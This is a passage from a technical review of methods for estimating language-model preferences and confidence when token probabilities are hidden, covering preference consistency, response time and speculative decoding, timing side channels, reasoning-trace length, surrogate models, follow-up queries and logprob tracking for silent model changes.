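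In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgments about preferences are consistent with each other. They gave six models descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and others asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

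Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $350 and $280. X is then worth $50 more than its price and Y only $20 more, so the price of Y would have to fall by $30 to make the flights equally good. If the model instead estimates that Y could cost $10 more and still match X, that implies Y is the better choice, which contradicts its first estimates.

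The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for the set of item values that best fitted all of a model's average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a share of the listed price. For 48 comparisons per model, it also shows how often the two kinds of question conflicted by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Conflicting amounts | Opposite choices |
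|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The errors were small for flights and apartments but large for hotels. Qwen had a low rate of conflicts, possibly because its answers varied too much between calls for the test to detect conflicts reliably. It also had the largest hotel error, so the low rate probably doesn't mean that it was more consistent.

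In most comparisons, the two kinds of question agreed well enough about which offer was better that an evaluator could often trust the direction of a preference, but they didn't agree well enough about its size. The model stated amounts on behalf of an imagined person, so the results don't show that forced choices about its own preferences are equally inconsistent. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison.

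A small change in the purpose of a choice can alter the ranking. Jee and Shaw asked which film a model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste, and also which film it would recommend to a general audience. The recommendation question produced a different ranking from the others. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a critic might also recommend a film other than their favourite, but scores from one kind of question can't replace answers to the other.

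### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A good fit shows that a model's answers to one kind of prompt follow a consistent order. To show a stable preference, the scores also have to predict what the model does in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time, so the scores don't depend entirely on the A or B format, but the questions were still hypothetical.

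A test of writing quality produced a much weaker result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted scores of seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for a high-scoring one in 51.2% of decisive comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Text written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with text from the ordinary prompt, so the models were able to write better. They also wrote worse when the outcome was chosen to be harmful.

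This is strong evidence that fitted scores can predict choices very well even when higher-scored outcomes don't motivate better writing. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences, because a person may prefer one charity to another and still write an equally good essay for either. The scores might predict what a model chooses when its choice has consequences, even if they don't predict how hard it works.

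An evaluator could test this by fitting the scores to forced choices between tasks, then giving the model new pairs and letting it start on whichever task it picks. The evaluator would compare the predicted probabilities with how often the model picks each task, because counting only correctly predicted winners would hide errors in strength. If metaphors are predicted to win 90% of the time but win only 60%, the scores rank the tasks correctly but overstate the gap between them. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can also compare the score gaps with the logit margins for the same pairs, averaged over both orders, to see whether the gaps were already wrong in the original prompt or only became wrong in the new setting.

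## Do response time and length reveal uncertainty?

If a model picks a metaphor task over a sorting task every time, counting its choices can't show how strong the preference is. With people, researchers can use response time, because people tend to choose faster when they clearly prefer one option. An evaluator can time the replies from any API and measure their length. Whether these measurements are evidence of a model's preferences depends on what makes its replies slow or long.

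### Why response time works for people

Psychologists often explain quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, then picks that option. Evidence builds up fast when the person strongly prefers one option, but it wavers when the options are almost equally attractive, so the choice takes longer.

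Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, show how to combine choices with times. Let v be the drift, the rate at which evidence builds up in favour of X, and let b be the threshold, the amount of evidence the person needs before choosing. If P is the probability of choosing X, then:

P = σ(2bv)

average time = (b / v) × (2P − 1)

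The first formula is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, with a score difference of 2bv. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of the threshold b and the drift v. Someone who picks X 80% of the time might have a strong preference and decide hastily, or a weak one and decide carefully. Response times separate these cases, because a person with twice the threshold and half the drift makes the same choices but takes four times as long.

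Response times help most when someone almost always picks the same option. With b = 1, the average time is 0.87 units for someone who picks X 80% of the time, 0.43 for someone who picks it 99% of the time, and 0.29 at 99.9%. A hundred choices are often too few to distinguish the 99% person from the 99.9% person, but the second person's average time is about a third shorter.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on data from an earlier experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. They fitted the model to 100 choices per person and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Predictions that used response times were more accurate than those based on choices alone.

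Response times also depend on a person's usual speed and the complexity of the task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one person. On simulated data, this method matched a standard Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The simulation was designed so that stronger preferences produced faster responses, so the result shows how much response times can help when they do track preference strength.

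### What sets a model's response time

A standard language model runs every token through the same layers instead of computing until it reaches a threshold. The amount of computation is about the same whether the most probable answer has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and the sampler then makes one random draw. The time to produce a single letter therefore gives no information about the logit margin.

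Total response time depends mostly on how much the model writes. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie explain in *Time Will Tell* (2024) that a model reads the prompt quickly and then spends a nearly constant time on each new token. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 500-token reply takes about ten seconds.

Server load and network delays add noise to response times. Prompt caching is harmless when an evaluator counts answers, but it biases timing by speeding up repeated prompts, so it could make the second of two identical questions look easier than the first. Timing can still reveal facts about the system, and *NightVision* used it to help estimate model size.

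Some designs do vary the amount of computation from token to token. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) lists several, including mixture of depths, which trains a model to skip layers it doesn't need for an easy token. This is the closest counterpart to a person who stops deliberating early. But the model learns which layers to skip, so researchers would have to check whether it skips more when its logit margin is large.

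### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also makes a model's speed depend on the text. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token, then the process repeats.

Let q be the draft model's probability for a token and p the large model's. The large model always accepts a drafted token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p / q. Suppose the draft model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, while the large model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The large model then always accepts a drafted A, but accepts a drafted B only half the time and otherwise replaces it with A. The final token is A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as if the large model had generated it alone.

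The average acceptance rate, as given in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025), is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of the two probabilities:

acceptance rate = Σ min(p, q)

In the example, the rate is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the large model instead gives A 0.4 and B 0.6, the rate is 0.4 + 0.4, which is also 0.8. The two large models have opposite preferences but would run at the same average speed. The table shows the rate for other large models with the same draft model.

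| Large model's probability of A | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |

The rate measures how closely the two models agree. It is highest when the large model's preference for A matches the draft model's, at 0.6, and falls as the large model's preference grows beyond that. With this draft model, a stronger preference for A therefore makes the large model slower, whereas people respond faster when their preference is stronger.

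An evaluator who knew the draft model's probabilities and saw which draft tokens were accepted would still gain little. Estimating an acceptance rate of 0.8 takes about as many calls as estimating an answer's probability of 0.8 by counting, and the evaluator would then have to find out which of the two possible large models had produced that rate. A one-letter reply also leaves almost no difference in speed to measure. The large model produces at least one token per pass even if it rejects the whole draft, so rejecting the letter adds at most one pass, for the marker that ends the reply.

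In practice, a model's uncertainty is only weakly related to whether drafted tokens are accepted. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) measured both for about 100,000 drafted tokens, using a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Acceptance was lower when probabilities were more spread out, but the rank correlations were only between −0.15 and −0.20. Ordinary chat had both the most spread-out probabilities and the highest acceptance rate, which Abdellatif attributes to both models favouring the same stock phrases. The study covers one pair of small, old models, but the formula gives a general reason to expect a weak link.

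*Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that anyone with logprobs from two models can easily calculate the acceptance rate for speculative decoding. It also estimates that a rate of 80% doubles the output of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token, which gives providers a strong reason to use the technique. Speculative decoding therefore probably affects the speed of commercial models, and evaluators usually know nothing about the draft model.

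### What eavesdroppers inferred from timing

Most research on timing is about privacy, specifically what an eavesdropper could learn about a conversation from encrypted traffic. Carlini and Nasr found that variations in response speed revealed the topic of a conversation on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

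Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used the pattern of how many tokens arrived at once, which shows where the large model accepted a draft, to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. The table shows their accuracy for four kinds of speculative decoding. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
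|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |

At the higher temperature, accuracy fell sharply for every method except REST, probably because the model's replies to the same question varied more. This suggests that the pattern identifies a particular text. It doesn't show how sure the model was of what it wrote.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to inferring a model's answer from its response time. When a model classifies a text and explains its decision, its explanations tend to be longer for some classes than for others, so the total response time gives a clue to the class. Adding example explanations to the prompt made this difference larger. With these examples, the success rate for identifying GPT-4o's answer was 86.9% using the number of tokens and 74.7% using response time over the internet.

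Inferring a model's answer from the length of its response gives an evaluator no new information, because they can already see the answer. The average difference in length between classes also reflects how the model tends to explain each one. A model that writes more when it calls a review negative isn't necessarily less sure of that label.

Later work found that timing usually revealed less than the size of the data packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether traffic from 28 models revealed that a user was asking about money laundering. They used a score on which 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. For DeepSeek R1, the best score was 99.4% from packet size and 65.4% from timing. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 98.6% and 76.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 78.5% from packet size and 83.4% from timing.

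Providers have since made these signals harder to use. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed replies, which hides packet sizes but not timing. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that Mistral added a similar feature. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though they judged that the remaining risk was probably not practical.

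Some providers also send several tokens in one message. McDonald and Bar Or estimated about 18 tokens per message for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. An evaluator who times such a stream can't measure how long any single token took, so they might miss a slowdown at hard choices even if one occurred.

### Is longer reasoning a sign of doubt?

Reply length is a more promising signal, especially for models that reason before answering. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests whether answers are more often correct when the reasoning trace is shorter. It covers ten sets of questions and six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, all derived from Qwen2.5.

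For OpenThinker2-32B, one of the models studied, trace length predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on difficult graduate-level questions to 0.810 on trivia. Full-sequence probability, which requires logprobs, did only slightly better, averaging 0.744. Althoubi summarizes the study's AUROCs as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the same kind of model before reasoning training.

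Trace length also performed about as well as stated confidence, and the two measures carried partly different information. Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum beat either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. An evaluator who already asks for a confidence figure can add trace length without querying the model again.

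They considered three explanations for why trace length works:

- **Difficulty.** Hard questions might need more steps and also produce more errors. But among questions of similar difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, length still predicted errors better than chance.
- **A side effect of training.** A common training method penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, which could teach a model to ramble when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with a version that removes this bias. The AUROC of length still rose, though only from 0.558 to 0.591.
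- **Forks in the reasoning.** Words such as "maybe" and "wait" tend to appear where the model's next-token probabilities are spread out and the reasoning could go several ways. Longer traces contain more of them, with a typical rank correlation above 0.8. Counting only the word "maybe" often predicted errors nearly as well as length did.

Althoubi disputes the third explanation. He found that the number of hedging words predicted correctness for Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.807. After he removed the part that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. He concludes that hedging words predict errors only because they indicate length. But if forks make traces longer, removing the effect of length would also remove most of the effect of forks. Testing whether length still predicts errors after allowing for hedging words would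 help to separate the two explanations.

He also found that length can reveal uncertainty in models without reasoning training. On MATH-500, its AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across his eight models, and the averages for reasoning (0.872) and non-reasoning (0.878) models were almost identical. Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest.

The type of question mattered more. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The highest figure was on AMC, a set of competition problems. Althoubi suggests that length varies little on the mostly factual and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues used, which makes it a weaker signal.

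Lucky guesses also limit any confidence measure on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K) × c. Nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is:

maximum AUROC = K / a + ½ × (1 − K) × c / a

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA Diamond questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 18.1% of the answers. It would be equally uncertain about its lucky guesses and its wrong ones, so the maximum AUROC for predicting correctness from uncertainty is 0.735. An AUROC of 0.70 would be close to the maximum on these questions but mediocre on open-ended ones. This limit doesn't apply to preferences, which have no right answers to guess.

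Length was also the signal that transferred worst between benchmarks. Its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four, whereas the sequence's logprob predicted correctness better on the new benchmarks for six of the eight models. Question format, rather than unfamiliarity, may explain some of the drop, because about three-quarters of the problems outside MATH-500 were multiple choice. Either way, a good result on mathematics is no reason to expect length to work as well elsewhere.

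Length can also change for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) lists training for brevity, effort settings and prompts that ask for concise reasoning. A 2,000-token trace might also be short for one model and unusually long for another. Evaluators should therefore compare lengths only within the same model, effort setting and prompt format.

Some APIs report how many reasoning tokens a reply used, so evaluators can sometimes measure the length of a reasoning trace even when the provider hides the trace itself. The length of a summary is no substitute, since a summary may compress a long trace more than a short one. Response time is a rough alternative when there is no token count. But under speculative decoding, response time depends on the share of drafted tokens the model accepts as well as on length (*Semi-Clairvoyant Scheduling of Speculative Decoding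 Requests to Minimize LLM Inference Latency*, 2025).

### Human hesitation and long traces

Problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer reasoning traces, which may lead readers to interpret a long trace as hesitation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) tested how far this similarity goes by reanalysing human and model attempts at the same problems. Human response time and trace length were modestly correlated on 400 visual puzzles, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models.

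Within a single puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early, while models' traces were longer when they failed. A set of intuitive reasoning problems showed the same pattern. On a third set, which tested relational reasoning, whether models' failed or successful attempts had longer traces depended on how Wang fitted the data, and each model had made only five to eight errors.

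The data contain one attempt per model on each problem, so the comparison within a puzzle is between different models. It doesn't show that when one model answers the same question several times, its longest trace is the most likely to be wrong. The results do show that people and models can rank problems the same way by difficulty but take longer for different reasons. A slow person may be making progress, while a model with a long trace may be repeating itself. In the relational problems, wrong traces contained more repeated phrases than right ones of similar length.

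### From correctness to preference

No published study appears to have recovered a model's preferences from its response time or the length of its reasoning. The evidence on length concerns whether answers are correct, and the evidence on timing mostly concerns private inputs. A model may also reason for longer when two tasks appeal to it almost equally, since a close choice could produce more forks in the trace. But length could also depend on the subject. A model might discuss both sides of a moral dilemma at length because its training rewards balance, and then choose the same action every time.

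Researchers could test this on an open-weight model. They would give it many pairs of tasks with descriptions of similar length, sample 100 replies to each pair in both orders, and compare average trace length with how one-sided the choices were. If length tracks preference strength, the most evenly split pairs should have the longest traces. Comparing only pairs on the same topic would reduce the effect of topic, much as Kaufmann and colleagues compare human answers only within one person.

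The length of a reasoning trace would be most useful for pairs on which the model always makes the same choice, because repeated sampling adds little information there. To test whether length tracks preference strength on those pairs, researchers would need a separate measure of strength, such as how much money the model would give up to get the option it prefers. If shorter traces went with larger amounts, length would indicate preference strength in models, as response time does in people. Without such a result, an evaluator can reasonably use a long trace to decide which pairs to sample more often, but not to estimate a probability.

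## Can another model or follow-up questions supply the missing probabilities?

An evaluator who can't see a closed model's probabilities can use those of an open-weight model as a surrogate. The evaluator can also ask the closed model a series of yes-or-no questions about its answer and combine the replies. Both methods can predict whether an answer is correct, but they are less suited to measuring a preference.

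### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Suppose a closed model answers that river A is longer than river B. The evaluator gives the same question to an open-weight model and reads the probability of A. If it is 0.3, the closed model's answer gets a confidence score of 0.3. For an answer of n tokens, the evaluator runs the surrogate once over the question and answer together and takes the geometric average of the token probabilities:

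score = exp( (1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.42. The method takes little compute because the surrogate doesn't have to generate any text.

An early version used a different score. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, paired answers from GPT-4, which returned no probabilities at the time, with Llama 2 70B's confidence in its own answers. If GPT-4 chose A and Llama gave B a probability of 0.7, GPT-4's answer scored 0.7 even though the models disagreed. The score therefore reflects how easy the question is for Llama. The table shows averages over 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, and its last column gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

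| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.650 | 16 points |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.657 | 24 points |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.699 | 12 points |
| Same, with stated confidence from repeated replies | 0.741 | 16 points |

The surrogate, Llama, was barely better on its own than stated confidence at separating GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. Combining the two helped because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions, and Llama's probabilities could rank the questions within that group. Giving Llama a weight of only 0.1% raised the AUROC to 0.692.

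The surrogate's calibration was worse because Llama was less accurate than GPT-4. On one set of science questions, GPT-4 was right 94% of the time and the surrogate's confidence was off by 37 points on average, so its confidence must have been far too low on most of the questions. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the method's success to the same questions being hard for both models. The questions GPT-4 got right overlapped more with those Llama 2 70B got right (a correlation of 0.39) than with those the smaller Llama 2 13B got right (0.19).

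### Why a good surrogate can differ from the hidden probability

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested the probabilities that one model assigns to another model's answer, using open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU exam questions, these probabilities predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the spread of the answering model's own probabilities.

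The surrogate did better because its probabilities differed from the answering model's. A useful surrogate gives a low probability to answers that the model got wrong with high confidence. A surrogate that copied the hidden probabilities exactly would give those answers a high probability and miss the errors. A high AUROC for correctness is therefore not evidence that a surrogate has recovered the hidden probabilities.

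The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. With Qwen 7B as the surrogate for Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. On mathematics problems, the method also did much worse (0.623) than asking the second model for its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched (0.898), although that check takes more computation.

Tests on newer models give mixed results. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open-weight surrogates to judge code and tool calls from agents, including two closed models they don't name. On 139 solutions to programming problems, they asked a large surrogate whether the code was correct and read the probability of "yes". That probability had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Across five other sets of tasks, a smaller surrogate's average advantage was only 0.022.

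Zhao and colleagues also found that a higher probability sometimes predicted an error. If a correct tool call needs an unusual value, the surrogate may assign a higher probability to a common default value. An evaluator who assumes that probable answers are correct would then trust the wrong calls, so they use labelled examples for each kind of task to learn whether a higher probability indicates a correct answer or an error.

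*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The probability that a surrogate model assigned to an agent's final action looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures barely better than chance. As with stated confidence, scores that hardly vary can be well calibrated and still useless for finding failures.

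### Do a surrogate's margins track the hidden ones?

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared models' logit margins directly. They gave 11 models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's margins that a straight-line fit to another's explains. Between five smaller open models and six accessed through APIs, r² ranged from 0.097 to 0.845, with a median of 0.669. The six included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model, but also large Llama models.

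Models from the same family didn't always match each other better. GPT-4o's margins tracked those of Llama 3.3 70B (0.852) about as well as those of GPT-4.1 (0.838). Much of this agreement arose because both models answered correctly, which gave them positive margins when the answer was yes and negative ones when it was no. The agreement therefore doesn't show that a large open model is a good stand-in for a closed one. Over all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718, but among questions that both models got right, it fell to 0.214 when the answer was yes and 0.197 when it was no.

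Selecting questions this way narrows the range of margins, which by itself lowers r², so agreement on strength may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. These figures are still a better guide than 0.718 to what a surrogate could reveal about preferences, because preferences have no right answers that would lead both models to agree. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, the median was only 0.224 even without this selection.

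Two models can have different probabilities even when r² is 1. If every margin in the closed model were twice the surrogate's, the fit would be perfect, but a surrogate probability of 0.8 would correspond to a hidden one of 0.941. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's validity rather than assuming it. They could not include Claude or GPT-5 models because these returned no logprobs.

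### Asking the model follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, kept the original model and asked it about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" summed to one. They then trained a linear predictor on answers they had already marked right or wrong:

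P(correct) = σ(w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₀z₅₀)

Here zⱼ is the probability of "yes" to question j, and the weights w are learned from the training data. The full predictor also includes a few direct measures of confidence. A reply can be useful even if it is false. If a model says "yes, I can explain" more often when its answer is wrong, that question gets a negative weight. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences still gave some information about correctness, though generally less.

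The table compares this method's AUROC with those of two methods that measure agreement between repeated answers: self-consistency, which counts how often ten samples agree, and semantic entropy.

| Questions | Model | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Llama 3 70B | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.953 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
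| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.696 | 0.688 | 0.678 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | GPT-3.5 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.732 |

Follow-up questions worked extremely well for Llama but were no better than repeated sampling for the GPT models on general knowledge. They were clearly better for GPT-4o mini on mathematics.

An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate each probability of "yes" by asking the question k times. Sam and colleagues prove that, with n marked answers for training, the error in the fitted weights shrinks at a rate of 1/√n + √n/k. So k has to grow faster than √n to guarantee that the error shrinks toward zero.

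In an experiment with GPT-3.5, replacing the probabilities with simulated samples lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. This is weak evidence that sampling is harmless, because the AUROC on that dataset was only 0.589 with the real probabilities, already close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The experiment also drew its samples from probabilities that the API had returned, so it didn't test a text-only API.

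Sampling ten replies to each of 50 follow-up questions takes 500 calls per answer, while about 100 calls are often enough to measure a preference by counting choices. The follow-up questions would be worth the extra calls only if they revealed something counting can't, such as how strong a preference is when the model always makes the same choice.

### Why correctness transfers better than preference

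Two models that each get 80% of two-option questions right will give the same answer 68% of the time even if their errors are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because both answers depend on the same facts. Models also tend to find the same questions hard. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this, reporting that a model trained to predict the correctness of many models predicted the others' correctness as well as its own.

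A choice between metaphors and sorting has no correct answer that would lead two models to agree, so any agreement has to come from similar training. Models share some preferences. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models pick tasks and start on them, the models tended to favour technical work over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. *I play of the cello* (2026) found that models trained mainly on English had similar preferences between alternative wordings, but models with a different language focus didn't necessarily share them.

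Choosing a surrogate from the same family helps only a little. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models by their uncommon answers to one-word questions. Of the 93 models with a family member in the study, 56 matched a family member most closely, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Models in the same family can also make different choices, as the 70B and 405B Llama models did when naming likely travel destinations.

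A surrogate model can have different preferences from the closed model even if their weights are identical. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utility scores to a model's task choices under six personas, including a slacker and a mathematician, and each had a different pattern of preferences across topics. A closed model may have hidden instructions that the surrogate lacks. If a surrogate chooses metaphors with probability 0.9, the closed model may well prefer them too, but its hidden probability could be 0.1. The surrogate is least reliable for unusual preferences, as is a model's guess about itself from general knowledge.

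Follow-up questions avoid this problem because the closed model answers them itself. But although an evaluator can train a correctness predictor with an answer key, a preference predictor needs the model's actual choices. The evaluator would have to sample many choices from the closed model first, or train the predictor on open-weight models and assume it also works on the closed one.

### Checking a substitute on open-weight models

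Evaluators can test any substitute on models whose probabilities they can compute:

1. Choose open-weight models from several families and prompts like those planned for the closed model, such as 200 pairs of tasks in both option orders.
2. Compute the answer-token probabilities and logit margins from the weights. If the closed model always reasons, use open reasoning models and count their answers over many replies instead.
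3. Apply the substitute to the same prompts, using only the information and settings that the closed model's API allows.
4. Compare the results with the known values, checking rank order and absolute error separately.
5. Fit any correction on some prompts and families, and test it on others.
6. Apply the substitute, with its correction, to the closed model.

Wang and Zhang also treat ranking and calibration as separate requirements for a confidence score. The table uses four pairs of tasks and two invented substitutes to show why both checks in step 4 are necessary.

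| | Known probability | Substitute X | Substitute Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Pair 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Pair 3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Pair 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Average error | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Substitute X ranks the pairs perfectly but exaggerates every preference. A correction fitted to known probabilities could remove most of that error. Substitute Y has half X's average error, but it can't rank the pairs, and no correction could fix that.

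The test in step 5 should leave out whole model families, since a correction can depend on the models used to fit it. Sam and colleagues trained a predictor on Llama 3 8B, and its AUROC on the 70B version was 0.830, compared with 0.894 for a predictor trained on the 70B model itself. They didn't test transfer between families. They could also identify GPT-4o mini among four models almost perfectly from the replies to their follow-up questions, so weights fitted to one family may not suit another.

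Evaluators should also check that the substitute fits a model's own probabilities better than another model's, as Song and colleagues did when they tested self-reports.

The last step assumes that the substitute relates to the closed model's hidden probabilities as it does to open models' known ones. Nobody can test this directly while the probabilities stay hidden, and the closed model may be larger, be trained differently and reason before every answer. Results from the follow-up method are a reason for caution, since its AUROC on general knowledge was about 0.95 for Llama but 0.68 for the GPT models, even with a predictor trained for each.

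Evaluators can partly test a substitute in two ways. They can try it on a closed model that still returns logprobs, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, and compare its estimates with those logprobs. They can also compare its estimates for the target model with counts of that model's own choices. Counts are a good check when the choices are mixed, but not when every reply is the same. The substitute is therefore hardest to test for strong preferences, where it would add most to what counting already shows.

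## What do evaluators lose when token probabilities are withheld?

Without token probabilities, an evaluator can still estimate an ordinary preference by tallying the answers in about 100 replies. Evaluators lose more when they test for tiny changes in a model or for replies it rarely gives. Researchers have measured this loss most precisely for silent changes, in which a provider alters or replaces the model behind an API without telling users.

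If a model changes without notice during a preference study, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a shift in its choices came from the new model or from a new prompt. They can repeat a control question to check, but with text alone, this reveals only large shifts.

### Detecting a change from one token

In logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues developed, the evaluator sends the single token "x", requests a one-token reply and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The evaluator makes ten such requests as a baseline and compares them with ten later ones.

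Logprobs fluctuate between identical calls, so a difference between two single readings proves nothing. The evaluator therefore averages each token's logprob within each batch and measures how far apart the averages are:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the two batches, and n is the number of tokens seen in either. To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, a permutation test repeatedly shuffles the 20 requests into two random groups of ten and recalculates S. If only 1% of the shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

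To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method tells altered models from unaltered ones. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one round of requests an hour.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
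| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Text comparison | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the benchmark test overlap, so logprob tracking may not be much more accurate overall. But it costs less than a two-thousandth as much and was far better at detecting small cuts to a model. It reliably detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, while the benchmark test needed the removal of one in 16 and the text comparison needed half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

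The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting ten new readings every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

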